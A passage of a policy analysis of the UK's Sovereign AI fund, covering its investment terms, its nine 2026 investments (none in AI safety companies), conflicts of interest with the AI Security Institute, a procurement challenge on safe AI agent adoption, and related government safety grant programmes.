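None of the public shareholders in the earlier cases invested to make AI safer. The UK government's Sovereign AI fund also has a much broader purpose than safety, but it names safety among its priorities and asks for start-ups that can turn interpretability or verification research into products. It launched on 16 April 2026 with £500 million, and the Chancellor added £140 million in the Budget that autumn. By the end of November, the fund had announced nine equity investments, none of them in a company whose main product is AI evaluation, interpretability or verification.

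### What a company gets

The fund buys shares in British companies directly. It promises early-stage investments of up to £10 million, alongside private investors and on market terms (Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026)). According to Wraight's *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal* (2026), the usual stake is between £1 million and £10 million. At the launch, the fund's chair, James Wise, described his team as venture investors who back companies "we believe are national priorities and on commercial terms" (Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026)).

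Unlike a private investor, the state can also offer start-ups time on public supercomputers. Each start-up can get up to 1 million hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), enough to run 114 of these chips for a year. If a commercial provider charged £2 an hour, that would be worth £2 million. Six start-ups received computing time at the launch without selling any shares. DIGIT reports that the fund obtained a right of first refusal on later investments in some of them. This gives the fund time to study a company before investing, but it could also let the state take a place in a funding round that a private investor wanted.

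The fund pays for ten visas per company, and applicants get a decision within one working day. Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI Fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026) puts the cost of a visa at £3,000 to £14,000, so ten are worth £140,000 at most. The speed probably matters more than the money. In alignment research, where skilled people are scarce, fast visas would mostly move researchers to Britain from other countries and add few to the field.

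Two further schemes fund work instead of buying shares. One offers up to £100 million in government contracts for new AI products. The other, the Strategic Assets Programme, funds datasets and automated laboratories that many start-ups can use. According to the International Trade Administration (2026), a US government agency, the fund planned to expand that programme to as much as $215 million, subject to approval. A scheme like this would be well suited to funding a shared collection of AI models with planted backdoors for testing auditing tools.

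### What the fund means by safety

The fund began with five priorities, one of which is "Trust, Safety & Assurance". Sovereign AI's *Request for Founders* asks for five kinds of company under that heading:

- makers of tools for evaluating AI systems, attacking them to find weaknesses, and repairing them
- makers of monitoring and auditing systems for AI agents in regulated industries
- makers of software for governance and legal compliance
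- makers of privacy technology that lets sensitive industries use AI
- founders who can turn research on verification or interpretability into products

An investment under this heading could still do little to reduce the risks from AI. Compliance software may help a bank fill in forms faster without changing how its AI behaves, and privacy technology mainly protects data. Secure hardware could fit here or under "Compute & Infrastructure", but the current wording of both leaves it out.

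The fund justifies this priority partly in terms of national influence. It argues that Britain doesn't have to build every model if it can define the conditions under which people trust them, and that the country's large regulated industries make demanding first customers. The second point is a good answer to the problem that ARPA-E's inventors and CHERI's developers ran into, provided that hospitals and banks do buy the tools.

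### The nine investments

The fund made its first investment, in Callosum, on the day it launched, according to Sovereign AI's *Our first investment* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company* reported the second, in Ineffable Intelligence, later that month. The government had announced backing for Isomorphic Labs by 20 May, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). The last column of the table lists the fund priority closest to each company's product.

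| Date (2026) | Company | What it makes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Callosum | Software that runs AI across different types of chip | Compute & Infrastructure |
| Late April | Ineffable Intelligence | AI that learns from its own experience | Foundation Models |
| By 20 May | Isomorphic Labs | AI for designing medicines | Health & Life Sciences |
| July | CuspAI | AI for designing new materials | Scientific Discovery |
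| 30 July | Olix | Chips for running AI models | Compute & Infrastructure |
| 14 October | Augur | Software that detects unusual behaviour in public places | No clear match |
| 5 November | Potential Sciences | AI for chemistry and drug design | Health & Life Sciences |
| 11 November | Fractile | Chips for running AI models | Compute & Infrastructure |
| 23 November | Agon | Simulated battlefields for training and testing military AI | Physical & Industrial AI |

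Three of the nine deals were in computing and none were in safety. The six companies that received only computing time are Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* says their work ranges from decoding DNA to national security.

Ineffable Intelligence may be the investment furthest from the fund's safety priority. Its founder, David Silver, formerly led research at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. Sovereign AI (2026) says that the company wants its systems to "go beyond the limits of human knowledge". If they succeed, people may find it harder to check what the systems have learned, which is a reason to want interpretability tools. The fund has so far not invested in such tools.

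The chip companies, Olix and Fractile, are a milder case. Both want to make AI models cheaper to run. That would let a developer use a second model to monitor the first more closely, but it would also let everyone run more powerful agents for longer. Buyers will probably spend most of the savings on running agents, since that earns them money.

### Is testing military AI a safety technology?

Agon comes closest to being an exception. Developers of military AI now do much of their training in the real world, which is slow and expensive. Agon's "virtual battlefield" would let them test a model against realistic simulations. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) gives the example of checking that an AI system still works as intended when an enemy disrupts its communications. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan,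 said the company would contribute to "defence AI that's been built in the right way".

Agon's simulator can improve safety by catching faults, such as a drone attacking the wrong target after it loses contact with its operator. It can also train the drone to fight better. Agon's chief executive, Tristam Constant, said the company exists to "train, test, and evolve" autonomous defence systems so that they outperform an adversary's. The company also plans to build its own AI models. Verifiers and interpretability tools are hard to classify because they too can serve both safety and capability, but Agon is open about wanting the capability.

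Agon therefore doesn't belong in the count of safety companies on present evidence, though sales mainly to military safety testers could change that judgement.

Augur's software tracks incidents across many cameras and other sensors to protect public spaces and infrastructure, according to Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in security start-up Augur*. It is safety technology only in the everyday sense, because it monitors people, whereas an AI assurance company would monitor AI systems. The fund is also giving Augur time on the Isambard-AI supercomputer to train on more camera data.

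### Why there is no safety company yet

Seven months is a short time. Suppose the fund gave its five original priorities equal weight, so that each deal had a one in five chance of going to safety. The chance of seeing none in nine deals would be

0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13

or about one in eight. If the fund meant to put only a tenth of its deals into safety, the chance would be 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent. A run of nine is therefore mild evidence against equal weighting and no evidence at all against a smaller commitment. After another 20 deals without a safety company, even the smaller commitment would be hard to believe, because the chance of that would be about 5 percent.

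A shortage of suitable companies may be another reason, since many of the best safety groups are non-profits and have no shares to sell. But a government market survey in 2024 estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in Britain, 84 of them specialists. Most of them probably sell consultancy or compliance work and will never grow fast enough for a venture investor, though it would be surprising if none of the 84 was worth a £1 million stake.

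The fund's growth mission explains more of the pattern. Its strategy describes a "single mission" of helping British founders start companies, expand them at home and succeed worldwide. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists four criteria for awarding computing time: relevance to UK capability, a path to growth, technical quality and a real need for the computing time. A company that audits AI models could meet all four, but it would get no credit under them for reducing risk. When the government enlarged the fund in the Budget, it added a sixth priority, "Physical & Industrial AI", which covers robots, autonomous systems and manufacturing.

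Wise seems to take safety seriously, calling AI capabilities "only half the battle" in the fund's appeal to founders. But an investment team whose success depends on growth will usually choose a fast-growing chip company over a small auditing company. The government could reserve part of the money for safety, and a tenth of £640 million would be £64 million. The team should be free to spend the reserve on contracts or leave it unspent, because a strict spending deadline would repeat the mistake of Canada's labour-sponsored funds.

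### Small stakes in very large rounds

Several of these companies had little trouble finding private money. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) says Fractile raised more than £500 million at a valuation of over £5 billion from investors including CapitalG, Lightspeed and Redpoint. An investment at the top of the fund's usual range would have made up less than 2 percent of the round and bought about 0.2 percent of the company.

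CuspAI raised $450 million, according to Sovereign AI (2026), and the same £10 million would have been about 3 percent of that. Olix had completed a $220 million round months before the fund joined its next round, which the UK government described as a "nine-figure fundraise".

In rounds this large, the state's money most likely displaced private money and added little or nothing to the total, as it probably would have at Goodfire. The state's endorsement might have attracted other investors, but Lightspeed and CapitalG hardly need a new government fund's help to identify good chip companies.

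Fractile's case would look different if the state's stake were much larger. Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile* cites a pre-announcement report in The Telegraph that the fund was investing "hundreds of millions of pounds". The whole round was about $700 million (£535 million), so an investment of that size would have made the state one of the largest investors. Even £200 million would be nearly a third of the enlarged fund. The figure may be for the whole round rather than the state's share. The government could clear this up, but it treats individual investments as commercially sensitive.

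The fund can make more of a difference in smaller rounds. Agon raised $70 million at a valuation of $450 million, so £10 million would have been almost a fifth of its round. UKTN's *First investment from the UK's £500m Sovereign AI fund announced* (2026) reports that Callosum had raised only £7.5 million in February, so a few million pounds could have paid for many more engineers. Still, its February round, two months earlier, suggests that private investors were interested.

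Potential Sciences raised an eight-figure sum from the fund, at least seven other investment firms, and individuals including Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The company is also getting time on public supercomputers, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026). That time may add more than the money, since private investors can't offer it. But it is limited, and giving it to start-ups leaves less for university researchers.

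The formula for added investment doesn't measure whether companies stay in Britain, which the fund could fairly say is one of its aims. A founder who would have moved to California may stay for visas, computing time and a government customer. Keeping the company could benefit the economy even when the state's money displaces private money. It would improve safety only if the company's location changes what it builds or who can inspect it.

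Three of the nine companies also took money from a second state-backed investor. The British Business Bank joined the funding rounds for Ineffable Intelligence and Fractile, and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF), which invests in technology with both civilian and military uses, joined Agon's. The total public stake in these three companies is therefore larger than Sovereign AI's, and outsiders can't calculate it. NSSIF is the closest British equivalent to In-Q-Tel, and its tie to the security services could give Agon an early customer.

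### A contract for safer agents

The procurement scheme comes closer to paying for safety than any of the share purchases. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) announced it on 31 August. Three of its four initial challenges are for more capable or cheaper AI: a more productive health service, AI for soldiers in the field, and more efficient computing.

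Under the fourth, "Enabling safe AI agent adoption", companies can propose a way for the officials in charge of an organisation's information security to judge the risk of using a particular AI agent for a particular job. They can instead propose ways to make an agent less risky by changing its design, monitoring it or limiting what it can do. The government prefers solutions that can spread widely, such as those built on open-source software.

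This design is close to the one the US Air Force's results support, because it states a problem and lets applicants choose the method. It also gives firms a possible customer from the start. In an earlier notice, the government said it was considering contracts of up to £5 million lasting 12 to 24 months, so the first results may not arrive until late 2027 or 2028. If the four challenges shared the money equally, the one on agents would receive £25 million.

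The challenge covers cyberattacks and operational failures, and its stated aims include supporting the rapid adoption of agents. It does not call for tests of whether a model is deceiving its users, although monitoring could catch some deception. Open-source software may earn shareholders little, as with seL4, but the companies keep their intellectual property and could sell support or a paid version.

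### Owning, testing and regulating the same companies

At the launch, the government said that companies in the fund would get independent product validation and the chance to shape regulation. Both can greatly help a start-up. But validation by the government isn't independent when the government owns part of the company, and a company that helps to write the rules may write them in its own favour.

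The UK government also runs the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, mostly by agreement with the developers. Both the institute and the fund began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. If Ineffable Intelligence builds a powerful model, the institute will want to know whether it is dangerous, while the fund will have a financial interest in the company's shares rising.

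The state has little money at stake. If a bad test result cut the value of a £10 million holding by a fifth, the state would lose £2 million, a negligible sum in a government budget. Reputation is the larger worry. Ministers have publicly praised these companies, and Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, called the fund the government's "bet on Britain". An official who has to publish a damning report on one of the companies may expect ministers to be unhappy about it.

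The conflict can also involve individuals. The government appointed Ian Hogarth, a general partner at the venture firm Plural, to chair the institute. Plural has also invested in Augur, according to its *Why we invested in Augur*. Hogarth agreed measures with the department's top official to manage possible conflicts. Augur doesn't build the kind of general-purpose model that the institute tests, so this overlap is less serious than a stake in a frontier developer would be.

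The fund's managing partner, Suzanne Ashman, came from private venture capital. In May 2026 a parliamentary question asked how the government had ensured that personal or political connections did not influence her appointment. Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026) records Narayan's answer that Ashman was the strongest of more than 60 candidates in a five-stage process. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) adds that ministers took no part in the recruitment and that she stays out of decisions where she has a real or perceived conflict of interest.

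Outsiders would find such recusals easier to trust if the fund published, after each deal, which staff had stayed out of the decision and why. The fund can't cite secrecy as easily as In-Q-Tel can, because it is a civilian fund that announces its investments in press releases.

The fund could also help the institute by investing only in developers that agree to let the institute test their models and publish the results. A shareholder with 0.2 percent of Fractile can't impose that condition after the deal, but the state can ask for it beforehand, when it is offering a million GPU hours. The fund's published terms for computing time already require due diligence and compliance with the law, and a testing requirement would be a modest addition.

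### The grant routes to the same technologies

The UK government already funds interpretability and verification, mostly through grants. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government modelled partly on DARPA, runs two of the programmes in the table, and the AI Security Institute runs the other three.

| Programme | Budget | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | £59 million | Mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave |
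| Scaling Trust (ARIA) | £50 million | Ways for AI agents with different owners to cooperate securely |
| Alignment Project (the institute and partners) | £27 million | Research on keeping AI systems to their developers' intentions |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (the institute) | £8.5 million | Research on protecting society from AI's wider effects |
| Challenge Fund (the institute) | £5 million | Research on safeguards, control and alignment |

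Together these budgets total about £150 million over several years, nearly a quarter of the enlarged Sovereign AI fund. All of it is for work on safety or security. For comparison, Coefficient Giving's single grant to Resolution was about £120 million.

Safeguarded AI began with a plan for AI systems that have to prove an action is safe before taking it. In outline, it works like this:

1. Experts build a mathematical model of the system that the AI will control, such as an electricity grid.
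2. They specify which outcomes are unacceptable.
3. An AI system proposes a way to run the grid, along with a proof that it will keep within those limits.
4. A simple, trusted program checks the proof and blocks the proposal if the proof fails.

As with Boeing's helicopter, the guarantee depends on the assumptions behind the proof, which here include the accuracy of the model in the first step.

ARIA had also planned to spend £18 million on a new organisation that would develop the AI for the third step. In late 2025 it dropped that plan because commercial AI models were improving quickly, and put more effort into the tools for modelling and checking. The change was sensible, since Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's models have since become good at writing proofs. An investor that already owned shares in a proof-writing company could not have changed course as easily.

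The institute's grants are smaller and more numerous. Its first round of Systemic AI Safety Grants supported 20 projects with up to £200,000 each. The Alignment Project started with £15 million in July 2025 and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 projects across eight countries. It is too early to say how much of the research will prove useful.

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the increase. The institute, which tests OpenAI's models, now depends on the company for about a fifth of this programme's budget. This creates a conflict of interest even without a public shareholding. The sum is too small to give OpenAI much power over the institute, but a researcher who hopes for another grant might hesitate to embarrass a donor.

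The grants and the venture fund could work well in sequence. A team could develop a verification tool with ARIA's money, adapt it for a hospital under a procurement contract, and sell shares to Sovereign AI once other hospitals wanted to buy the tool. The fund has asked for founders like these, who can "productise" verification or interpretability research. The grant stage would give the fund evidence that the tool works, and the procurement contract would give it evidence that somebody will pay for it, neither of which a pitch alone can provide.
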